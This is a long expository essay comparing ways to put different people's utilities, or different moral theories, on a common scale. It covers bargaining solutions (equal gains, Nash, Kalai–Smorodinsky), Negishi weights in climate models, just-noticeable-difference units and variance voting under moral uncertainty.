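*Disagreement point axioms and the egalitarian bargaining solution* singles out equal gains for two people by requiring, among other things, that a better fallback always help the person who has it and that the rule not depend on people's names. The second requirement, symmetry, sets the ratio of gains at 1 to 1, but in whatever units we happened to write down. If we double Ben's numbers and apply the rule again, it is still symmetric, but Ana's share goes from 0.38 to 0.61.

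In *The Nash Bargaining Solution and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* (2012), Rachmilevitch describes a basic division in bargaining theory. The Nash rule treats utilities as numbers that can't be compared between people, while the equal-gains and summing rules treat them as measuring something concrete, such as willingness to pay.

### A scale from rankings

Echenique and Núñez (2026), in *Compromise by "multimatum"*, try to derive the scale from rankings alone. They measure an outcome's worth to a person by the fraction of all possible outcomes that the person likes no better, then choose the outcome that makes the lower of two people's scores as high as possible. One of their illustrations uses the same two utility functions as the pie example. If every division has equal weight, giving Ana a share x beats a fraction x of the alternatives for her and a fraction 1 − x for Ben, so the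 compromise is an even split.

They also describe a procedure that leads to this compromise when each person knows what the other wants. An arbitrator can run it without knowing anyone's preferences. Ana proposes a set of divisions, and Ben either picks one or replies with a set at least as large, from which Ana must pick. If her set covers a fraction m of all divisions, Ben can reply with the divisions that give her a share from 0 to m, and she will take m. Her best set of that size gives her shares from 1 − m to 1, and Ben will accept 1 − m if it is no more than m. She therefore gets 1 − m if m is at least one half and m if it is less, so her best choice of m is one half.

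The result depends on how we weight the divisions, as it does with variance normalization. In the pie example, the compromise is always the median division. If we listed the divisions in equal steps of Ana's utility instead of equal steps of pie, the median division would give her a utility of √x = 1/2, so her share would fall to a quarter. Echenique and Núñez acknowledge that the weights need to be a natural and accepted measure of size, and leave deriving them from first principles to future work. Their method also covers only two people.

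### Gains or sacrifices?

Treating people equally can also mean equalizing their sacrifices instead of their gains. Nalebuff describes negotiating with a company 2,000 times the size of his own over how to divide $5 million in savings. The larger company argued that the money mattered much less to it, so it should get $4 million to make the two sides' gains in utility roughly equal. Nalebuff's side replied that if the money mattered so little, the larger company could easily give up $4 million, which would make the two sides' sacrifices roughly equal.

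The *equal-loss rule*, which Youngsub Chun proposed in 1988, formalizes this reply. It equalizes how far each person falls short of the best they could have got. On the original scales, Ana and Ben could each get a utility of at most 1, so equal gains and equal losses both give Ana a share of 0.38. When we double Ben's utilities, equal gains raises her share to 0.61, while equal loss lowers it to 0.25 because each slice Ben gives up now counts as a larger loss.

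Experiments don't settle which idea of fairness people follow. Nalebuff cites a 1974 study by Nydegger and Owen in which people divided tokens worth different amounts to each of them, and the results were closer to equal sacrifices. But in one game from a 1979 study by Roth and Malouf, three of nine pairs chose equal gains exactly and five others came close.

The *Kalai–Smorodinsky rule*, which Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky proposed in 1975, removes the dependence on units. A person's best attainable gain is the most they can gain without pushing anyone else below the disagreement point. The rule scales this gain to 1 for each person and then equalizes the scaled gains, so Ana gets 0.38 of the pie whatever units Ben uses. After this scaling, equal gains and equal losses coincide, because everyone who gains 0.62 also falls 0.38 short of their best attainable gain.

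*Fairness in Bargaining and the Kalai-Smorodinsky Solution* (Rachmilevitch 2011) shows that, for two people, the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution is the only scale-free rule that gives each person at least the smaller of what equal gains and equal loss would give them. If we choose units in which both people's best gains are the same, equal gains and equal loss pick the same outcome, so any rule that meets the requirement must pick it too. A scale-free rule must then pick that outcome in all other units. With three or more people, no scale-free rule meets the requirement.

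The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule is close to range normalization, but it uses the disagreement point instead of each person's worst option. It has the same weakness. If we remove every division that gives Ana more than half the pie, her best gain falls from 1 to 0.71. Her share then drops from 0.38 to 0.27, although the rule would not have chosen any of the divisions we removed. The Nash and equal-gains rules still choose the same divisions as before. Adding an option can also hurt someone under the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule. Suppose the best outcome gives Ana and Ben a gain of 1 each. If we add an option that gives her 2 and him nothing, and lotteries are available, the rule gives her 1.33 and him 0.67.

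The Nash rule gives different answers depending on whether we apply its axioms to gains or sacrifices. In Nalebuff's example, Abe and Bea divide a serving of broccoli. Bea would like all of it, while Abe wants at most two thirds. The axioms give each of them half when applied to gains, but give Abe one third and Bea two thirds when applied to sacrifices. Nalebuff shows that, under a weaker version of Nash's last axiom, any efficient rule that gives the same answer both ways must choose an outcome between the Kalai–Smorodinsky outcome and the one with the highest sum of utilities on a zero-one scale. For the pie, Ana's share must then be between 0.25 and 0.38.

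### Where summing and equal gains agree

If we multiply Ben's units by 0.5, Ana gets 0.17 of the pie under equal gains and all of it under the highest-sum rule. If we multiply them by 2, she gets 0.61 under equal gains and 0.06 under the highest-sum rule. As the multiplier grows, her share rises steadily under equal gains and never rises under the highest-sum rule, so the two rules agree at exactly one multiplier, 0.87. Both then give her one third of the pie, which is the Nash outcome.

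In *Utility Comparison and the Theory of Games*, Shapley (1967) proposed that a solution is acceptable only if some scaling of utilities makes it both efficient, meaning it has the highest total, and equitable. For bargaining problems, only the Nash outcome meets this condition. According to Matveenko's *Bargaining powers, a surface of weights, and implementation of the Nash bargaining solution*, Yaari (1981) interpreted the two criteria as utilitarian and egalitarian in *Rawls, Edgeworth, Shapley, Nash*.

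The following proof is based on *Utilitarianism Meets Egalitarianism* (Garrabrant, 2022). Suppose there are n people, lotteries are available, and some outcome gives everyone a positive gain. We consider only outcomes that leave nobody below the disagreement point. We take the outcome with the highest product of gains and choose each person's unit so that they gain exactly 1 there. Changing units multiplies every product by the same constant, so this outcome still has the highest product, which is now 1.

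It also has the highest sum. Suppose some other outcome gave gains v₁, …, vₙ that added up to more than n. We could then choose that outcome with a small probability p and the Nash outcome otherwise. The product of expected gains would be

(1 + p(v₁ − 1)) × … × (1 + p(vₙ − 1)) ≈ 1 + p(v₁ + … + vₙ − n).

For small enough p this is greater than 1, which is impossible because 1 is the highest product. So no outcome has a sum above n. That means no outcome can give everyone more than 1, so the equal-gains rule picks the Nash outcome too.

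Conversely, suppose that in some units an outcome gives everyone an equal, positive gain and has the highest sum. We can scale the units so that each gain is 1. In every other outcome the average gain is then at most 1, and a product of n nonnegative numbers is never more than their average raised to the power n. So no outcome has a product above 1, and the equal-gain outcome, whose product is 1, is the Nash outcome.

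The converse requires equal gains, not just the highest possible gain for the worst-off person. In a comment on his post, Garrabrant gives an example in which one of three people can never gain more than 1. If we make that person's unit small enough, they are always the worst off, and many different divisions between the other two satisfy both criteria.

Matveenko proves the theorem by comparing slopes, which gives another way to recognize the Nash outcome. It is the point where raising one person's gain by 1% lowers the other's by 1%. At x = 1/3, Ana needs a share about 2% larger to raise her utility by 1%, and this takes 1% of Ben's share.

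He also asks whether a group could find the right units by trial and error. Suppose the group sets the units so that the current division has the highest sum of utilities, then redivides the pie to equalize gains in those units, and repeats. If Ana's share starts at 0.25, it moves to 0.38, 0.31, 0.35 and 0.33, and settles at one third. But if the edge of the feasible set were a quarter circle, the process would alternate between two outcomes forever.

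The theorem also explains why we can't easily tell which rule people follow. If Ana gets a third of the pie, she and Ben might be maximizing the product, or they might be maximizing the sum or equalizing gains in units we can't observe. *Consistency of data with bargaining theories* (2014) proves a much more general result, that when nobody observes the utilities and the disagreement point is fixed, any data that fit one of the three rules also fit the other two.

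The theorem is limited as an argument for the Nash rule, because the fact that two ideas of fairness agree in certain units doesn't show that those units measure how much people really gain. If we knew that Ana's and Ben's original units were comparable, equal gains would give Ana 0.38 and the highest sum would give her 0.25, and we would have to choose between the two results or find a reason to compromise.

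### What counts as disagreement?

These rules replace a list of options with a single fallback, so their results depend heavily on that fallback. The table shows Ana's share of the pie under four assumptions about what happens if talks fail.

| If talks fail | Equal gains | Nash | Kalai–Smorodinsky | Highest sum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody gets any pie | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.38 | 0.25 |
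| Ben gets half, and the rest goes to waste | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.19 | 0.25 |
| Nobody gets any pie, and Ben makes Ana worse off by 0.5 | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| A coin flip decides who gets the whole pie | 0.38 | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.25 |

If Ben owns half the pie, it seems reasonable for him to get more. The third row is more troubling, because Ben gets more only by threatening to hurt Ana. The equal-gains split depends only on the difference between their fallbacks, so the threat gets him as much as owning half the pie would. The rules count Ana's escape from harm as part of her gain from the agreement. Someone with the power to take everything from other people could therefore claim a large share of what those people already have.

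We could ignore threats by setting each person's fallback to the utility they can guarantee whatever the others do, but this still rewards people who have the power to hurt others. We could instead base the fallback on what we predict everyone would do if no agreement were possible. To predict this, game theorists look for a Nash equilibrium, in which nobody can do better by changing only their own action, but there may be several equilibria that benefit different people.

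Neither method works well for an AI system that serves several users. The system acts on their behalf, so it is unclear what each user could do alone. If the system is dividing a resource, an equal split is one natural fallback. In the pie example, an equal split leaves nothing to negotiate, since any change from it makes Ana or Ben worse off.

Another proposed baseline is a lottery that picks a user at random and uses the outcome that this user prefers. The last row of the table uses this baseline. The choice of units then matters less, because each user must do at least as well as under the lottery. Ana needs at least a quarter of the pie to match an even chance of getting all of it, and Ben needs at least half. Her share therefore stays between 0.25 and 0.5 whatever the units. Under equal gains, doubling Ben's units raises it only from 0.38 to 0.42.

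The random fallback also makes the outcome depend on how many people are on each side. Suppose ten users share a system that must adopt one of two policies. Nine prefer policy A and one prefers policy B, and each gets a utility of 1 from their preferred policy and 0 from the other. If the fallback is that the system does nothing, which is worth 0 to everyone, equal gains picks each policy with probability one half, so the single dissenter has as much influence as the other nine together. The Nash rule picks A with probability 90%. If the fallback is a randomly chosen user's preference, A already has a 90% chance, and no agreement can make everyone better off, so equal gains keeps that chance at 90%.

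Users can still manipulate this fallback. Suppose Ben pretends that his favourite outcome is one where he gets the whole pie and Ana also suffers a loss of 1. An even chance of this outcome would lower her fallback from 0.5 to 0, and equal gains would cut her share from 0.38 to 0.13. The system would need to rule out such outcomes in advance or have a way to check what users really want.

### People who can gain almost nothing

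Garrabrant points out that equal gains has a counterpart to the utility monster in someone like Oscar the Grouch, who hates everything and can gain almost nothing.

Suppose Ana, Ben and Oscar are dividing a pie, and their utilities are 3, 2 and 0.01 times their shares. Equal gains gives Oscar 99% of the pie, and everyone gains about 0.0099. The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky rules give each of them a third, and the highest sum gives everything to Ana. (With two people, the Nash outcome always lies between equal gains and the highest sum. Rachmilevitch used utilities like these in 2023 to show that this fails for three. Ben gains 0.67 under the Nash rule, but almost nothing under equal gains and nothing at all under summing.)

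If Oscar is satisfied after one crumb, we can easily fix this by raising everyone's gains together until his can't go any higher, and then continuing with Ana and Ben. Garrabrant describes a rule of this kind. But if more pie always makes Oscar very slightly happier, he never reaches his limit, and the rule gives him nearly all the pie again. So a tiny change in his preferences can completely change the result.

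Rescaling Oscar's utilities prevents him from taking the whole pie, but it gives him as much weight as people who care far more about it. It also doesn't help if he prefers that nobody eat any pie. Then he can't gain from any agreement, so equal gains leaves everyone at the disagreement point, which gives him a veto over the group. We could exclude people who can't gain, but then nothing would protect them from the agreement, even those with good reasons to oppose it.

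### Groups that prefer a coin flip

Suppose Ana and Ben have one concert ticket, and each would gain 1 unit of utility from it. Equal gains requires them to flip a coin, because this gives each an expected gain of 0.5. As a group, they strictly prefer the coin flip to giving Ana the ticket and to giving it to Ben. No individual who maximizes expected utility would have such preferences, because the expected utility of a gamble is never higher than the utility of its best outcome.

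Harsanyi's theorem implies that a social ranking must be a weighted sum of people's utilities if it meets the expected-utility conditions and respects unanimity. Equal gains and the Nash rule respect unanimity here, so they must violate one of the expected-utility conditions. The theorem about the Nash outcome doesn't remove this conflict, because the units in which that outcome has the highest sum can change from one problem to the next. With equal units, Ana and Ben's total is 1 whoever gets the ticket, so maximizing the sum gives no reason to flip the coin.

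Equal-gains rules violate the condition that mixing the same chance of something else into two gambles should never change which of them is better. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the organizers will insist on giving the ticket to Ana. Under these rules, if Ana and Ben plan ahead, they should agree that Ben gets it otherwise, since this gives each a 50% chance. But if they consider only the case in which they are free to choose, they should flip a coin. So what they should do when they are free to choose depends on what would have happened if they weren't.

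This also means they have to stick to their plan. If Ben wins the coin flip and they apply the rule again, they will have to flip once more. A defender of equal gains can accept this, since Ana had a fair chance and has no complaint about losing. The coin flip is harder to defend when people can compensate each other. If Ana would pay up to $100 for the ticket and Ben would pay up to $40, she can take it and give him $50. Ben gets more than the ticket is worth to him, and Ana is left with $50 of value, the same as her expected value from the coin flip.

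## Scaling by the marginal value of money or another standard good

Ana's and Ben's offers for the concert ticket suggest another way to put their utilities on one scale, which is to measure both in dollars. The rule divides each person's utility function by the value to them of one more unit of a standard good. If the good is money and the person has wealth w, then

s(u) = u′(w),

the marginal utility of money, or how much the person's utility rises per extra dollar. After the division, a small sum of money adds the same amount to everyone's utility. The rule doesn't need a list of options, so nobody can change the scales by adding copies of an option.

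Suppose an option would raise someone's utility by a small amount g. Giving up m dollars costs them about m·u′(w), so the most they would pay for the option is about

m = g/u′(w).

This is also their gain after normalization. The sum of everyone's normalized gains and losses is therefore the total that the winners would pay minus the total that the losers would need as compensation, which is the test used in ordinary cost-benefit analysis. For large changes, normalized gains differ from what people would pay. The normalized gain g/u′(w) can exceed a person's wealth, but nobody can pay more than they have.

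### When a dollar counts the same for everyone

Economists often assume that utility is the logarithm of wealth, so a 1% increase in wealth adds the same utility whatever someone starts with. The marginal utility of money is then 1/w, where w is the person's wealth, so dividing by it multiplies their utility by w. Suppose Rosa has $100,000 and Sam has $10,000. A 1% increase in wealth raises each person's utility by about 0.01, but after normalization Rosa's gain counts as 1,000 and Sam's as 100, so she gets ten times his weight.

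The same happens with benefits other than money. If a quieter street would also raise each person's utility by 0.01, Rosa would pay about $1,000 for it and Sam about $100, so her gain would count as much as the gains of ten people like Sam.

This scaling also removes the case for redistribution. If we add up the original utilities, Rosa and Sam's total is highest when they have $55,000 each. After normalization, the total is

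100,000 ln a + 10,000 ln b,

where a and b are the amounts they end up with. With $110,000 to divide, this is highest when Rosa has $100,000 and Sam has $10,000, which is what they started with. If they had started with any other division, that one would have come out best. The result doesn't depend on the logarithm. Whenever extra money matters less to people the more they have, the rule sets its value equal at the current division, so moving money in either direction lowers the total.

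Ng argues that governments should still treat a dollar as a dollar when they judge particular projects, and leave equality to taxes and benefits. Suppose a project makes the rich $8 million better off and the poor $5 million worse off. If the government also takes $7 million from the rich and gives the poor $6 million, with $1 million lost in the transfer, both groups end up $1 million ahead. Higher taxes may discourage people from earning, but Ng points out that rejecting projects because they benefit the rich also discourages them. Rejecting this project would also give up its net gain of $3 million.

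The argument works if the taxes really change. Otherwise the poor have lost $5 million, and it doesn't help them that someone could have compensated them. An alternative is to weight dollars by how much they add to each person's well-being. Hammitt (2026), in *Judging Social Priority and the Marginal Utility of Income Among Individuals*, reports growing interest in cost-benefit analysis that does this. With logarithmic utility, each dollar would get a weight of 1/w, which exactly cancels the scaling.

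### Negishi weights in climate models

Climate economists use this kind of scaling in *integrated assessment models*, which combine the economy and the climate to estimate how far the world should cut emissions. Many of these models divide the world into regions and maximize a weighted sum of the regions' utilities. *Negishi weights*, named after the economist Takashi Negishi, multiply each region's utility by the inverse of its marginal utility of consumption.

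*Negishi welfare weights in integrated assessment models* (Stanton, 2010) describes the procedure. Modellers first run the model without weights and without trade or transfers between regions. For each period, they then calculate the weights that make an extra dollar of consumption count the same in every region. Finally, they run the model again with those weights.

One reason to use these weights is that they help modellers simulate markets. Negishi proved that the outcome of a competitive market maximizes a weighted sum of utilities if each person's weight is the inverse of their marginal utility of income at that outcome. The weights also keep the model from recommending huge transfers. Stanton quotes one group of modellers who feared that, without the weights, the much larger problem of underdevelopment would overshadow climate change.

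She mainly objects that the weights treat the present distribution of income as unchangeable, and that most people who use the results don't know this. She also finds the models inconsistent, because they give a dollar more weight in the present than in a richer future, but don't give it more weight in a poor region than in a rich one.

We can rule out transfers without using Negishi weights. Suppose two regions have equal populations and logarithmic utility, but consumption per person is $50,000 in one and $5,000 in the other. A climate policy would cost each person in the rich region $150 and save each person in the poor region $100 of damage. With Negishi weights, the policy fails by $50. If we add up unweighted utilities, it passes easily, because the rich lose about 0.003 each and the poor gain about 0.02. This holds even if no money can move between the regions. Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*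 on Stanton's article also makes the point that governments that can't redistribute income can still give everyone's utility equal weight when they choose policies.

Lang (2025), in *Optimal Carbon Prices in an Unequal World*, tested how much this matters in RICE, a leading regional model. He replaced the Negishi weights with equal weights and banned transfers directly. With a single global carbon price, the best price for 2025 was about 15% higher than under Negishi weights. When prices could differ between regions, they were higher in rich regions than in poor ones, and total emissions were 21% lower.

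Lang proves that equal weights raise the best worldwide price only if poorer countries prefer higher prices than richer ones do. In the simulations, Africa accounted for most of the difference. It had the highest damages and the fastest population growth, and its preferred price was more than twice that of the United States.

Recalculating the weights for each period causes another problem. As a region grows, its marginal utility of consumption falls and its weight rises, so the model treats people in fast-growing regions as caring more about the future than they do. Lang cites work showing that this changes how much regions save.

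Negishi weights don't fully separate climate policy from questions of fairness either. Lang, Kotchen and Gordon (2026), in *Coase Meets Negishi*, point out that climate damage and emission cuts themselves create winners and losers. Countries that benefit from cuts should pay for them if countries have a right to pollute, but polluters should pay if countries have a right to be free of pollution. Each principle leads to a different efficient outcome, with different payments between countries, and the weights implicitly mix the two principles.

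### A dollar for every moral theory

In the comments on *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, one reader suggested scaling moral theories the same way, so that a dollar is worth the same under each. Someone unsure between two theories would work out how much good an extra dollar could do under each theory, and divide that theory's utilities by that amount.

The commenter preferred this to range normalization because it doesn't let remote possibilities determine what we do. Most real decisions involve small changes from where we are now, so it seems reasonable to base the scale on such changes. One objection was that two theories that agree about almost everything could get very different weights if they disagreed about the value of the next dollar. The commenter replied that the value of a dollar does depend on the value of larger sums, especially if we can gamble. A dollar can buy a one-in-a-million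 chance of a million dollars, so if a million dollars would do 1,000 units of good according to some theory, a dollar must be worth at least 0.001 units.

The proposal works badly for theories on which money hardly matters, because dividing by a number close to zero gives them enormous weight. The commenter suggested replacing the dollar with a broad basket of resources, such as a small share of everything you own. He also thought that a large weight would do little harm, since a theory on which resources don't matter probably won't imply that we should spend them.

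This reassurance fails for theories that prohibit things. Suppose that avoiding a lie matters a billion times as much as a dollar on the absolutist theory in Sophie's case, and that $5,000 can save a life on the utilitarian theory. If a dollar is worth the same on both theories, a lie is as bad as losing 200,000 lives. Even with 1% credence in the absolutist theory, Sophie should let the murderer kill her family rather than lie. A broader basket of goods won't help if nothing she owns matters much on that theory.

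The commenter later noticed a more basic problem. Suppose someone has 60% credence in one theory and 40% in another, and spends $50 on each theory's recommended projects. On each theory, the value of spending x dollars on its projects is ln x, so an extra dollar is worth 1/x and the theory gets a scale of x. Multiplying the scales by the credences gives weights of 30 and 20, so the best split of the $100 is $60 and $40. But the scales are then 60 and 40, so the weights become 36 and 16, and the second theory should get only $31. The next recalculation gives it $23, and after ten rounds it has less than $2. As the theory receives less money, each dollar becomes more valuable on it, so its scale shrinks further.

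(If the credences were equal, any division would stay as it was, just as Negishi weights preserve any distribution of income.)

The commenter had first thought that a theory would gain weight as it received less. After finding the mistake, he still considered the method sensible for learning what someone values, but not for moral uncertainty. We could stop the slide by calculating the scales only once, but the result would then depend on where we started. If each theory starts with $50, the second ends up with $40, but if they start with $90 and $10, it ends up with about $7. He also suggested avoiding scales altogether by giving each theory a share of the resources now and leaving most of the bargaining until we understand the problem better.

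### The two-envelopes problem

The choice of standard good can reverse a decision even when we calculate the scales only once. Suppose someone thinks a human life is equally likely to be worth one chicken's life or a million chickens' lives. If we set the human's value at 1 on both views, the chicken is worth either 1 or 0.000001, which averages about 0.5, so a human is worth about two chickens. If we set the chicken's value at 1 instead, the human is worth either 1 or 1,000,000, which averages about 500,000 chickens.

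If we could save either one human or 1,000 chickens, we should save the chickens according to the first calculation and the human according to the second. Each calculation tends to rank the good with the fixed value lower, because the other good has a chance of being worth far more.

People call this the two-envelopes problem, after a puzzle in which one envelope contains twice as much money as another and you pick one at random. If yours contains x, the other seems equally likely to contain 2x or x/2, an average of 1.25x, so it seems you should switch. But by the same reasoning, you should then switch back.

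Reducing Suffering's *two envelopes problem for brain size and moral uncertainty* gives a version in which we can spare one human or two elephants from the same pain. On one view, all three count equally, so the two elephants together matter twice as much as the human. On the other, moral weight is proportional to the number of neurons, and an elephant in the example has a quarter as many as a human, so the two elephants together matter half as much. With equal credence in the two views, the two elephants are worth 1.25 times as much as the human on average, but the human is also worth 1.25 times as much as the two elephants on average.

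The essay distinguishes this from uncertainty about facts. Suppose we care only about a certain kind of brain activity, and we know that the human has 1 unit of it. If the elephants together have either 0.5 or 2 units, with equal probability, their expected total is 1.25 units and we should help them. This creates no paradox because a unit of brain activity means the same thing in both cases. If we are uncertain about which moral view is right, each view has its own unit, and the views provide no way to convert between them. Range normalization gives a tie between the human and the elephants, but Reducing Suffering doesn't recommend it in general and favors letting the views bargain over how to divide resources.

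Using dollars as the unit doesn't avoid the problem. If we would pay $1 million to save a human on either view, we have in effect fixed the human's value, and if we would instead pay $10 to save a chicken on either view, we have fixed the chicken's. We have some reason to fix the human's value, because we know from our own experience what human suffering is like and may be unsure only about chickens. But the two views could also agree about how bad a chicken's pain is, and we could be unsure how much more a human's matters.

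### Choosing a unit for people

The same difficulty arises when we add up people's utilities. Consider three households with the preferences used by Caradonna and Raines, but with larger sums of money. The first two households spend $10,000 each and the third spends $20,000. They spend 20%, 50% and 80% of their money on travel, respectively, and the rest on food. To raise $400, the government can increase the price of travel by about 1.7% or the price of food by about 2.4%.

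| Unit | Total loss from the travel tax | Total loss from the food tax | Better tax |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One dollar at current prices | 400 | 400 | Tie |
| 1% more of everything a household consumes | 2.6 | 3.5 | Travel |
| One dollar at reference prices, with travel twice as expensive as food | 618 | 523 | Food |

The travel tax falls mainly on the richest household. Measuring losses as a percentage of consumption gives that household no extra weight for being rich, so the travel tax does better. The last row uses a common method in economics, which measures a household's utility by the money it would need to be equally well off at a fixed set of prices. This gives the most weight to the household that spends most on travel, so the food tax does better.

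Caradonna and Raines object to the last method because the three utility functions have no common unit. Starting from some bundles of travel and food, no small change in consumption would raise all three by the same amount. So using the same reference prices for everyone isn't enough to make the numbers comparable. The second unit doesn't have this problem if we take the logarithm of each household's utility.

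A standard good can also be a change in probability. Suppose people are choosing between lotteries over money prizes, and everyone agrees on the best and worst prize. Caradonna and Raines show that if the standard good is a small shift in probability from the worst prize to the best, the result is range normalization. If it is instead a 1% increase in the probability of every prize except the worst, everyone's expected gain over the worst prize rises by 1%. Treating these increases as equally valuable for everyone means maximizing the sum of the logarithms of people's gains, which is the same as maximizing the product of the gains, as the Nash rule does.

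Control over the decision can also serve as a standard good, as in Armstrong's scheme from *Normalising utility as willingness to pay*. The resulting weights can be very different from those based on dollars. Suppose Rosa and Sam would each give up 5% of their wealth for control, which is $5,000 for her and $500 for him. Setting the value of control equal gives them the same weight, while setting the value of a dollar equal gives Rosa ten times Sam's weight. Armstrong couldn't fit the Nash rule into his scheme, but Caradonna and Raines's percentage increases provide a unit for it.

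### Marginal utility at the poverty line

Rosa gets more weight than Sam under dollar scaling because the rule measures each person's marginal utility at their own level of wealth. Fleurbaey and Zuber instead measure everyone's marginal utility at the same level of consumption, z, which they call the poverty line:

s(u) = u′(z).

If Rosa and Sam both have logarithmic utility, u′(z) is 1/z for both, so they get the same scale. A 1% gain then counts equally for each of them, and an extra dollar counts ten times as much for Sam as for Rosa.

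People can also differ in how averse they are to risk. Suppose one person's marginal utility is proportional to 1/c, where c is consumption, and a more risk-averse person's is proportional to 1/c². After normalization, an extra dollar at the poverty line is worth 1 to both. At half the poverty line it is worth 2 to the first person and 4 to the second, and at twice the line, 1/2 and 1/4. At the same level of consumption, the more risk-averse person therefore has greater priority below the line and less above it. As long as nobody likes risk, everyone below the line has priority over everyone above it.

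Fleurbaey and Zuber derive the rule by adding one condition to Harsanyi's premises: a transfer of money from someone above the poverty line z to someone below it doesn't make things worse if neither crosses the line. Harsanyi's theorem implies that the social ranking follows a weighted sum of utilities. Suppose Ana is just below the line and Ben is just above it. For a transfer from Ben to Ana not to make things worse, Ana's weighted marginal utility at z must be at least as high as Ben's. If we swap their positions, his must be at least as high as hers. The two must therefore be equal, so each person's weight is proportional to 1/u′(z).

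The condition can cover transfers from any richer person to any poorer one only if everyone has the same attitude to risk, because different people's weighted marginal utilities would have to be equal at each level of consumption.

Range normalization can violate even the weaker condition. Suppose we set utility at 0 for consuming nothing and 1 for living at the poverty line. If Ana's utility is proportional to √c and Ben's is proportional to c, an extra dollar near the line is worth only half as much for her as for him. Range normalization would then move money from Ana, just below the line, to Ben, just above it. When Fleurbaey and Zuber compare ways of dividing a fixed total, nobody rises above the line under their rule until everyone has reached it. With some preferences, a zero-one scale instead gives almost everything to one person.

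They also offer an argument that works even if some people like risk. It assumes there is some level of consumption at which adding a person makes a population neither better nor worse, provided everyone else is at that level too. It also assumes that when everyone shares the same risk equally, replacing one member with someone less averse to risk doesn't make the population worse off. Together with a version of the unanimity condition, these assumptions imply that everyone has the same utility and the same marginal utility at that level. If the marginal utilities differed, a small risk around that level could leave the more risk-averse person with the higher expected utility.

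The result still depends on where we set the poverty line, z. For the two people with marginal utilities proportional to 1/c and 1/c², doubling z doubles the first person's weight and quadruples the second's. The rule also assumes that a dollar at the poverty line matters equally to everyone, which seems wrong for someone like Lena, whose illness makes an ordinary level of comfort more expensive.

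### Just noticeable differences

In 1881, the economist Francis Edgeworth proposed a unit that takes account of such differences. He held that the smallest increase in pleasure a person can perceive should count the same for everyone. Psychologists use the term *just noticeable difference* for the smallest change a person can reliably detect, which usually means identifying it correctly 75% of the time.

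Argenziano and Gilboa (2018), in *Perception-Theoretic Foundations of Weighted Utilitarianism*, apply this to choices. Most people can't tell a cup of coffee from the same cup with one more grain of sugar, so they are indifferent between the two. If indifference were transitive, they would have to be indifferent between no sugar and a whole bowl of it. Argenziano and Gilboa therefore assume that someone prefers x to y only when

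u(x) − u(y) > δ,

where δ is the person's threshold. Doubling the utilities doubles the threshold, so the rule can use s(u) = δ. The scaled difference between two options is then the number of noticeable steps between them.

They derive the rule from a condition they call Consistency. If two allocations differ only in what one person receives, society should prefer one to the other exactly when that person does. Suppose we gradually improve what Ana has. While the change is too small for her to notice, society must be indifferent, and as soon as she notices it, society must prefer it. With continuous utilities, a change that raises Ana's utility by exactly her threshold therefore raises social utility by exactly society's threshold. The same is true for Ben, and it doesn't matter what the others have. Every noticeable step adds the same amount, so social utility is the sum of everyone's steps.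 (The proof covers allocations that are a whole number of steps apart. Between them, the sum is only approximate.)

This rule often agrees with common views about who has the greater need for something. A disabled driver may notice every extra 100 metres between a parking space and a shop, while other drivers barely notice the walk. An extra dollar a day is very noticeable to someone who is starving but not to someone who spends $500 a day. Lena would also get more weight than her colleagues if she noticed smaller changes in temperature and noise than they did, whereas the rules based on spread give her no extra weight.

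But a person can notice a difference without having much to gain from it. Argenziano and Gilboa consider two people who must share a fine bottle of wine and an ordinary one. The connoisseur notices many steps between the wines and the other person notices few, so the connoisseur gets the fine bottle. This seems unfair, particularly if the connoisseur developed a refined taste by being rich enough to drink good wine. They reply that the other person could learn to appreciate wine too. If we count steps over a long enough period, it can be worth giving that person some of the good wine now so that both can enjoy it later. This doesn't help someone who can't learn, or who is too old to benefit from learning.

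The unit also depends on the 75% threshold. If Ana's accuracy rises steeply as a change gets larger and Ben's rises slowly, raising the threshold to 90% will increase his δ more than hers, which gives her more weight relative to him.

Argenziano and Gilboa argue that data on people's choices are in principle enough to measure everyone's thresholds. Ng, who derived a similar rule in 1975, agrees only for cases in which people care about nothing but their own consumption. Even then, he doubts that market data are detailed enough and thinks researchers may need experiments.

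## Moral uncertainty: variance voting among theories

*Moral Uncertainty* uses variance normalization to compare moral theories, because a dollar or a saved life can't serve as a common unit for theories that value it differently. The resulting method, *variance voting*, scales the theories' choiceworthiness scores to the same variance, weights them by credence, and selects the option with the highest total. Whether the book recommends this method for a given pair of theories depends on how much information the theories provide.

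If two theories measure how much better one option is than another and share a unit, the decision-maker should add their scores directly, weighted by credence. Variance voting is for theories that measure these differences but share no unit. For theories that only rank the options, the book uses the *Borda Rule*, which scores an option by the total weight of the options ranked below it minus the total weight of those ranked above.

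Even closely related theories may lack a common unit. Utilitarianism adds up well-being, while prioritarianism gives more weight to gains for people who have had less. Suppose a prioritarian counts the square root of each person's years of life, and a drug would give each of two patients nine more years. Both theories imply that treating both patients is twice as good as treating one, so we might try using the value of treating one as the shared unit. If the patients are 16, this value is 9 for the utilitarian and √25 − √16 = 1 for the prioritarian. If they are 64, it is still 9 for the utilitarian but √73 − √64 ≈ 0.54 for the prioritarian. One prioritarian unit would then equal 9 utilitarian units in the first case and about 17 in the second.

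### Combining different kinds of theory

A person may have some credence in all three kinds of theory at once. The book rejects the obvious approach of combining them in steps, which would first merge the comparable theories, then use variance voting to combine the result with other theories that measure differences, and finally use the Borda Rule to bring in theories that only rank. The reason is cases like the following, in which theories U and V share a unit.

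| Theory | Credence | A | B | C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ranking only | 4/9 | 1st | 2nd | 3rd |
| U | 2/9 | 20 | 10 | 0 |
| V | 3/9 | 0 | 10 | 20 |

Merging U and V gives average scores of 8, 10 and 12 for A, B and C. The merged theory ranks C first and has 5/9 of the decision-maker's credence, so C wins. If she then loses all credence in U, the ranking-only theory has 4/7 of her credence and V has 3/7, so A wins. Giving up U therefore changes the winner from the worst option according to U to the best option according to U.

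MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord "very tentatively" prefer to normalize all the theories in one step. They give the same variance to the Borda scores of each ranking-only theory, the scores of each theory with no comparable partner, and the pooled scores of each comparable set. In the example, the gap between A and C is then the same on every theory. A beats C by 6/9 to 3/9 at first and by 4/7 to 3/7 after the decision-maker gives up U.

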